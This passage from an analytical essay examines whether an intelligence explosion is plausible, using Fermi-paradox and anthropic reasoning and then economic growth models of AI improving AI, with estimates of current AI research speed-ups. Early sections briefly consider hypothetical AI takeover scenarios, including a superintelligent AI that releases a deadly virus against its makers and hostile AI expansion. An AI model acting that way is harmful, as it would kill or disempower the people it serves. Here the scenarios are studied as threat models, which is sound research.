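A figure this low would explain why radio searches fail, but not why nothing has spread through the galaxy. Garrett grants that a civilisation of machines would be especially suited to space travel, so his explanation works only if the machines die along with their makers. He describes two main ways AI could end a civilisation. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons and a conflict escalates into nuclear war, which could destroy both the people and the machines. In the other, a superintelligent AI comes to see its makers as a nuisance and releases a deadly virus, which would leave the AI alive and free to expand. Only the war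 helps explain an empty galaxy, and in Garrett's account it happens before any AI is superintelligent, so it isn't a result of an intelligence explosion.

The war would also have to destroy almost every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues note that even if 99 percent of civilisations annihilated themselves, this would do little to explain the silence, since 10,000 out of a million would survive. Garrett's result also depends on the optimistic fractions. He acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower, which would leave the galaxy silent even if AI were harmless.

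### Expansion that we could not see

An intelligence explosion might produce AIs that stay at home or travel without drawing attention. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that AI acts as a "rationality filter" because people want to expand partly for prestige, and a rational AI would not. The paper rejects this as a universal rule because what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that aimed to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send out probes and archives, but it could do so quietly.

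This explanation is hard to reconcile with instrumental convergence (P4). If most final goals lead agents to seek resources, most AIs should want far more than a few quiet probes would bring them, and a single AI that didn't stay quiet could transform a galaxy.

Very fast expansion fits P4 better. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* considers an AI that spreads across the galaxy, about 100,000 light years, at 99.9 percent of the speed of light. It would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its expansion. At half the speed of light, the gap would be 100,000 years. More generally, for expansion at speed s and light at speed c, expansions that started in a fraction (s/c)³ of the past we can see would already have reached us. That fraction is one eighth at half the speed of light and 97 percent at 99 percent of it. People could not have evolved in a place that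 an expansion had already taken over, so they should usually find an empty sky if expansion is fast enough.

Another commenter replied that this does not remove the puzzle. If expansions were common, they would have filled the universe early, and most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model that takes both points into account. In this model, expanding civilisations appear at random, at a rate that rises as a power of time, as the hard-steps model suggests. They all spread at the same speed and visibly change the space they control. Hanson and colleagues estimate the power from Earth's history, the timescale from the date at which humans appeared, and the speed from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. They conclude that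 expanding civilisations move at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Their main argument for the model is that humans seem to have arrived early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some two thousand times longer, and a planet with more time has a much better chance of completing all the hard steps. Most advanced life should therefore appear long after today, unless something prevents it. Expanding civilisations would prevent it by filling the universe first. The argument is weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, or if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps.

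Even in this model, expansions are rare in any one place. Each expanding civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The model therefore allows very many intelligence explosions across the universe, but not frequent ones in the Milky Way's past.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that, on their middle estimate, we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber expanding ones by more than 10,000 to 1. If humans are typical, a ratio that high would put our own chance of starting an expansion, with or without AI, below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who thinks that an intelligence explosion on Earth is likely, and that it would probably lead to expansion, should therefore expect that no other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy.

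### How surprising is the silence?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that an empty sky is unsurprising, which would make all these explanations unnecessary. They think it seems puzzling because people use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, as though they were certain of it.

They illustrate the mistake with a toy example. Suppose the chance of intelligence arising around a star is the product of nine factors, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the average value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, about 21 percent of the galaxies come out empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product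 tiny.

The real uncertainty is much wider. Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues let their estimate of the rate vary over about 200 orders of magnitude. Their estimate of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. Before accounting for any observations of the sky, they give a 52 percent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

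The second figure limits how strongly the empty sky can count against the explosion conclusion. If every civilisation at our level has an explosion and spreads visibly, the chance of an empty sky is still at least 38 percent, because that is the chance that no other civilisation exists. If no civilisation ever has an explosion, the chance of an empty sky is at most 100 percent. The empty sky therefore favours "never" over "always" by at most about 2.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would drop to about 28 percent for "always", a modest change that leaves an explosion on Earth quite possible.

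Sandberg and colleagues then update their estimates to account for the silence. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53 and 99.6 percent, and in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 percent. The failure of radio searches adds only a few percentage points, while the absence of interstellar settlement has a much larger effect. Most of the change is in the most uncertain factor, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. Its median estimate drops by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation drops by a factor of two at most. They conclude that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence is very weak evidence about human extinction.

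This conclusion depends on most of the uncertainty being about the past. Sandberg and colleagues allow only two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the share of civilisations that become detectable, and say that radical uncertainty could change the result. Someone who seriously suspects that advanced AI nearly always stays quiet, for reasons we can't yet guess, has that kind of uncertainty.

### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

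SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers, undermines this reassurance. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that SIA puts much of the filter in our future. Imagine a billion suitable planets and two possible worlds:

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a planet reaches our stage | 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand |
| Civilisations at our stage | 1 | 1 million |
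| Chance that each then expands | Near certainty | 1 in a million |
| Expected expansions | About 1 | About 1 |

The two worlds produce the same number of expansions, so the absence of visible aliens does little to distinguish them. But the late-filter world has a million times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one. If we live in that world, we will almost certainly never spread through space. Hanson responded in *Very Bad News* by drastically raising his estimate of existential risk and became much keener on building refuges.

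The implication is different for AI. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace points out that an AI that takes over and then spreads through the universe would have passed the whole filter, just as a human civilisation would have by colonising space. SIA therefore counts against a hostile expansion as strongly as against a peaceful one. It favours disasters that leave nothing visible, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic, or an AI that kills people and then breaks down. Someone who accepts SIA should think extinction more likely than before, but attribute a smaller share of the risk to the kind of AI P4 describes.

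*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old our galaxy is. Knowing this rules out some possible worlds, but among the rest SIA still gives more weight to those with more civilisations at our stage. The simulated observers that Shulman and Bostrom consider are a more serious difficulty. SIA might favour a world in which some civilisations survive and simulate people like us, and we could then learn little about the world outside the simulation from our empty sky.

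### The doomsday argument

Grace's argument is related to the doomsday argument, which Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed and which uses no astronomical evidence. About 10^11 people have been born so far, so your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, is about 10^11. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 2 × 10^11 or 2 × 10^14. Under SSA, with all humans as your reference class, you reason as if you were equally likely to have any birth rank. The probability of having yours is 1 in 2 × 10^11 if the total is small and 1 in 2 × 10^14 if it is large, so your rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. If you had given the smaller total a probability of 1 percent, you should now give it about 91 percent.

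SIA cancels this shift. The larger total includes 1,000 times as many people you might have been, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000 before you consider your birth rank. Taking your rank into account then divides the odds by 1,000, which returns them to their original value.

SIA cancels the original doomsday argument but not Grace's, a contrast discussed in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. In the original argument, exactly one person has your birth rank, however many people ever live. In Grace's, the late-filter world has a million times as many civilisations at our stage, and so a million times as many people with your birth rank.

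Philosophers disagree about whether anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that they do, and that they must also accept even stranger conclusions. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reject Ken Olum's defence of SIA but deny that this commits them to the doomsday argument.

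Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, discusses a version of the doomsday argument based on importance instead of birth rank. It starts from the claim that we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever exist. If our era is a turning point and humanity then lasts for a very long time, we would be among them, so we should become more confident that humanity will not last. Mogensen does not think we have to accept this conclusion, but the argument applies directly to anyone who thinks that an intelligence explosion is near and that today's decisions will settle everything after it.

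Grace points out that whether SSA counts for or against an intelligence explosion depends on who belongs in the reference class. If the class includes AIs, an explosion that creates trillions of thinking machines would make us extraordinarily early members, so SSA counts heavily against it. If the class includes only humans, an explosion that kills everyone would keep the total number of humans small, so SSA counts in its favour.

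## When AI that improves AI speeds up and when it slows down

The accelerating loop (P2) concerns how fast AI could improve AI, and neither evolution nor the lack of visible alien civilizations is good evidence about that. Progress accelerates only if each improvement brings the next one sooner or makes it bigger, even as the easy improvements run out. Philosophers first argued about this in terms of intelligence, and economists have since expressed it in equations that make the requirements clearer.

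### Proportional gains and recalcitrance

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker could build a successor 10 percent more intelligent again. His argument requires the thesis to hold only until machines reach AI++, and only for some type of system that people can build. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, reaching it at 10 percent a generation takes 49 generations.

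His evidence for the thesis is brief. He suggests that a 10 percent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that give the next generation a gain of more than 10 percent. Even among people, he says, a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been used up. It can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine, so intelligence and design ability differ. Chalmers can answer the second point, because his argument also works for a narrower capacity that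 amplifies itself, such as programming ability. But Turing is then no longer a useful example, since it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything. The proportionality thesis clearly states what Good's leap needs, but there is very little evidence for it.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the problem into two quantities. As Thorstad sets out the model,

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

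Optimisation power is design effort weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does the designing and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom made the stronger assumption that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain the next unit. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

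Bostrom listed several reasons to expect that AI would be easy to improve, which he calls low recalcitrance. Developers could train an AI on a far larger library, run it on better hardware, or simplify an emulated brain so that it runs faster. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that only one clever software insight might be missing. Thorstad thinks this restates the hope that the argument was supposed to justify. A defender of Bostrom could point to language models, which gained broad abilities largely from more text and computing power. But that took years and enormous investment, so it supports Bostrom's claim about how AI could improve more than his claim about how quickly.

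### The growth exponent

A single equation covers both models:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly current capability affects the speed of improvement. At p = 1, an AI with twice the capability improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, the next four take the times shown below.

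| Doubling | Years at p = 0.5 | Years at p = 1 | Years at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Third | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

AI improves AI and capability keeps rising in every column, but progress accelerates only at p = 1.5. In that column, infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 years in total, so the equation gives singular growth.

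Chalmers's proportional gains correspond to p = 1 if every generation takes the same time. With one generation a year, a hundredfold increase would take nearly 50 years. He gets a faster process by adding that machines would run on much faster hardware than brains, which shortens the generations. Bostrom's assumptions correspond to p = 2, because both the machine's effort and the ease of each further gain rise with its intelligence. P2 requires p to stay above 1 for long enough to matter.

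### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's most developed objection is that research runs into diminishing returns. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would also face diminishing returns, because the difficulty comes from the problem, regardless of who works on it.

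The economist Charles Jones built this effect into a model of innovation in 1995, and most recent work on the self-improvement loop starts from his equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of given hardware. L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at once usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows down. In Jones's model, a growing population of researchers keeps technology advancing at a steady rate.

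Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, C. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when λ/β exceeds 1.

The ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This follows from Jones's equation when research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates. In that case, β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of effort, so each doubling of effort comes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough for the next doubling.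 If r is below 1, each round yields less than the next one requires.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. With β = 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and p is 0.85, so each doubling takes about 11 percent longer. Eth and Davidson (2025) use r this way in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and argue from past progress in software that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

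The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that the model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Consider his own example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, so keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. With a doubling every two years, chips improved by about twenty-one doublings in the same period, roughly five for every doubling of effort. Read as a value of r, this is far above 1. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with an accelerating loop, though the example doesn't show that r is above 1 for AI software, and better chips also need new factories, which take years to build.

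Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the calculation to more complicated loops. They multiply the elasticities of the steps in each loop, then add the results for all the loops. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 percent rise in an input raises the output by 0.5 percent. Their basic case has two loops. In one, existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds new algorithms. Progress accelerates if the total, which is the growth exponent p, exceeds 1. They conclude that an intelligence explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed, because diminishing returns or a weak step could hold the total below 1 even if AI does all the research.

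### Measuring intelligence

Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers know how to increase. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in every field had improved only linearly while computing power had grown exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises only linearly while hardware grows exponentially, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

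The argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure improvement. Ord, who doesn't discuss Thorstad, points out that the Elo ratings given to chess and Go programs are logarithms of playing strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning, and nothing about chess makes one description more correct than the other. Chalmers had conceded that if his own argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

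The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, as evidence that recalcitrance was falling. He reasoned that if capacity keeps doubling under constant effort, each additional unit must be getting easier to gain. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteenfold, and infers that recalcitrance has been increasing. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit gained, not per doubling. The last doubling of the period took about eighteen times as much research as the first but added about a million times as many transistors. Effort per transistor therefore fell enormously, almost as fast as Bostrom assumed.

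Recalcitrance rose only if each doubling of transistors counts as an equal step in intelligence. So Thorstad's criticism depends on his claim that intelligence improves far more slowly than hardware, not on the eighteenfold rise in effort. That claim is reasonable, and Bostrom doesn't answer it in this passage. Ord's point about Elo weakens the evidence from chess and Go, but it doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts or protein folding.

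Models based on r avoid much of this problem because they count researchers instead of measuring intelligence, but they assume that enough researchers can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, challenges this assumption with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Jones's model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

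### Tasks that only people can do

If AI can do only part of the research, the rest may limit the overall speed. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the remaining tenth. However fast they make the nine-tenths, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. He argues that fast, sustained self-improvement would have to overcome every major bottleneck of this kind.

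Tadepalli replaces Jones's single quantity of research labour with a large set of tasks, all of which AI research needs. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and L the number of human researchers. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. If AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited, research output would still be no more than

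L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. If nothing can make up for a shortage of their work (σ = 0), the limit is ten times what the researchers would achieve without AI, as in Thorstad's example. If other work can partly make up for it (σ = 0.5), the limit is a hundred times. Both limits are finite, so gains in efficiency can't sustain acceleration unless AI also keeps taking over more of the tasks.

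Automation without gains in efficiency fails because research output is also limited by the total supply of labour, human and artificial. A fixed stock of hardware running software of fixed efficiency supplies a fixed amount of AI labour, which has to cover more tasks as automation proceeds. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among artificial researchers, which has to continue because ideas keep getting harder to find.

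To find out how fast both have to improve, let A now be the general level of AI technology. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows as A^η and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). The supply of AI labour then grows as A^η, while the limit set by the human tasks grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)). In the long run, research output follows the slower of the two. If m is the smaller exponent, Jones's equation gives p = 1 + λm − β. Progress keeps accelerating only if λm exceeds β, which requires two conditions:

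λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

When η is 1, the condition on efficiency is the same as r > 1. The condition on automation is new, and exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. If λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, efficiency improves fast enough, since the ratio is 1.2. But each doubling of A must also let AI take over at least a quarter of the tasks that still need people. If it takes over only a tenth of them, progress eventually slows.

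This partly answers Thorstad. A bottleneck can remain as long as it shrinks fast enough, and Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even though some tasks are always left for people. But he assumes that automation continues at the same proportional rate throughout, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, as one thing AI might lack. Whether AI is meeting the two conditions is an empirical question, and Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is more likely to fall short.

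Neither Tadepalli's conditions nor the basic version of r includes the computing power that experiments need. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a much larger AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for chips. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and experiments, so that a 1 percent increase in labour alone raises output by half a percent. If the number of experiments is fixed, p becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p drops from 1.1 to 0.8, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than this, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and p approaches 1 − β.

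However, better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run more experiments in proportion to efficiency, the number of experiments grows along with the workforce and p returns to 1.1. This reply works best for experiments of a fixed size. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as the newest models, and those models keep growing, the number of experiments they can run may never rise much.

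### The time each generation takes

In all these equations, improvement is continuous, so each gain immediately helps with the next. But developers have to design, train and deploy an AI before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it greatly affects the fastest kinds of growth.

If capability follows the equation dA/dt = A², which has p = 2, and starts at A = 1 with time measured in units of three months, it goes to infinity after three months. Suppose instead that each AI of capability A takes three months to build a successor whose capability is higher by A². Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in fifteen months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

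Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations get shorter. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs that do research need two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

Ord's theorem states exactly what this requires. Let T_n be the time the nth generation takes and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Growth is singular if and only if

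- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the capability gains have a finite sum, capability never passes a fixed limit, however many generations there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

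Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. The times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so growth is not singular even if each generation multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is about a hundred years, and growth is singular even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

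Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but this affects only a small part of its ability and would soon stop helping. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training, but Ord expects training time to have a lower limit too. The fastest realistic growth is therefore faster than exponential but doesn't approach a vertical asymptote.

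The equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at all times, because every value of p above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. Neither can Tadepalli's model, in which lasting acceleration always ends in singular growth. A continuous model can produce such growth, for example if dA/dt = kA log A, but only within a narrow range of equations. When generations have a minimum length, such growth occurs whenever the gain per generation rises more than proportionally with capability.

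Criticisms of singular growth, the kind that goes to infinity, therefore don't affect most of P2, which requires only that progress accelerates enough to compress years into months. Thorstad calls singular growth the most common model of an intelligence explosion and says that it is hard to overstate how strong an assumption it is. Ord's theorem is a good reason to agree with his criticism of that model.

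### Why acceleration might stop

Thorstad argues that any path of improvement eventually meets physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces dangerous heat, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. A software-only loop avoids these limits because models of the loop already assume fixed hardware. But software must have limits too, and Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, so there was a lot of room for improvement until recently, but nobody knows how much is left. Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence, but that limit may be far beyond what today's hardware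 could support.

Ord writes that an explosion could stop at the limits of intelligence itself, of the best possible use of the available energy, of silicon chips, of neural networks, or of the training data. He warns against assuming that every explosion would continue to the highest of these limits. An AI at the end of an explosion could be far more capable than people but still have serious weaknesses.

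The growth exponent can also change along the way, because elasticities needn't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop can therefore speed up while the total is above 1 and then slow down when some input becomes scarce. Suppose p is 1.5 for the first five doublings in the earlier example, then falls to 0.5 because the tasks left for people start to limit progress. The fifth and sixth doublings each take three months. Progress then slows until the tenth doubling takes a year, as the first did. By then efficiency has risen about a thousandfold in 5.6 years, compared with ten years at a constant rate of one doubling a year.

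Acceleration can also end while progress is still extremely fast. Suppose each generation of AI is 50 percent better than the last, and automation shortens a generation from a year to a month, but no further. Growth is faster than exponential while the generations are getting shorter. Once they reach a month, growth is exponential, but capability rises about 130-fold a year, up from 50 percent a year at the start. Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible. Progress begins at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over, continues at a steady machine pace, and levels off as improvements run out.

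This bears on Thorstad's objection that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He is objecting to the hypothesis that AI progress will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this unlikely to begin with, and thinks a few suggestive arguments aren't enough to make it much more likely. He warns that rapid growth often fades, as world population growth did. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

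Population growth is also the best counterexample to the idea that acceleration is extraordinary in itself. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population growth sped up substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. An accelerating loop of people and ideas therefore ran for a very long time before it slowed. The claim that AI progress could accelerate for a few years is much weaker than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, so it needs much less evidence. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. But anyone who infers AI++ from temporary acceleration has to show that the acceleration lasts long enough to get there.

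Observing a loop in progress may not settle this. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continued forever, capability would still be finite on every date. The spurt could also end in the fourth month. Ord concludes that a value of p above 1 over some period is limited evidence for a lasting explosion, since later growth could be quite different. He suggests that researchers also track how p is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He also suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

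## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Whether AI progress can accelerate without more people or hardware depends on the returns to research, r, and on how much research effort better AI adds. Researchers can try to measure both. Historical data give rough estimates of r. How much effort AI adds depends on what happens inside a few companies, and until November 2026 most of the evidence about it came from those companies.

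### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs over the same period. Eth and Davidson did this for several fields and got a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli compares their range with estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

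| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Language models, the field closest to current AI research, have the highest central value. Three of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research and computing power kept growing, whereas a software explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware.

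That difference matters because most of the past gain in efficiency appears to have come from changes that depend on scale. In a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied the sources of this progress by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over the same years. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would help a small model as much as a large one.

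Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to a million has no effect. In this case, an AI that improved its algorithms on fixed hardware would soon stop becoming more capable.

They also give a reason why this may be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more and more compute. If the amount of hardware stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record doesn't show whether this search would succeed, because the leading companies never had to work for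 long with a fixed amount of hardware.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. In their model it can if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research,
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI,
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

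They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year. The efficiency figure is an estimate from language models. The research effort figure is based on staff numbers at leading companies, which grow two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold.

For the third number, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this.

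There is almost no direct evidence about the second number, so they calculate that it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

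The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey the company published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

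Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is probably too high. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and research speeds up less than the staff do if they still have to wait for experiments. The calculation also combines a productivity gain from one model with another model's score. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each further point has probably been rising.

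Revising the first number could also change the conclusion. A more recent estimate by Ho puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year across the whole development process. If research effort still only tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. But research effort has probably accelerated too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

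The second number can also be estimated without surveys. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer imply that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the effect on research as a whole. At 30 percent, a company would reach the threshold by spending about half its research budget on running AI, while at 15 percent even the entire budget would fall just short. The companies don't publish this share, though it would be one of the most useful figures they could release.

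### Where the trend might lead

Tadepalli starts from the two conditions in his model, that the cost of running AI must fall fast enough and that AI must take over research tasks fast enough. He expresses each condition as a return to research that must exceed 1.

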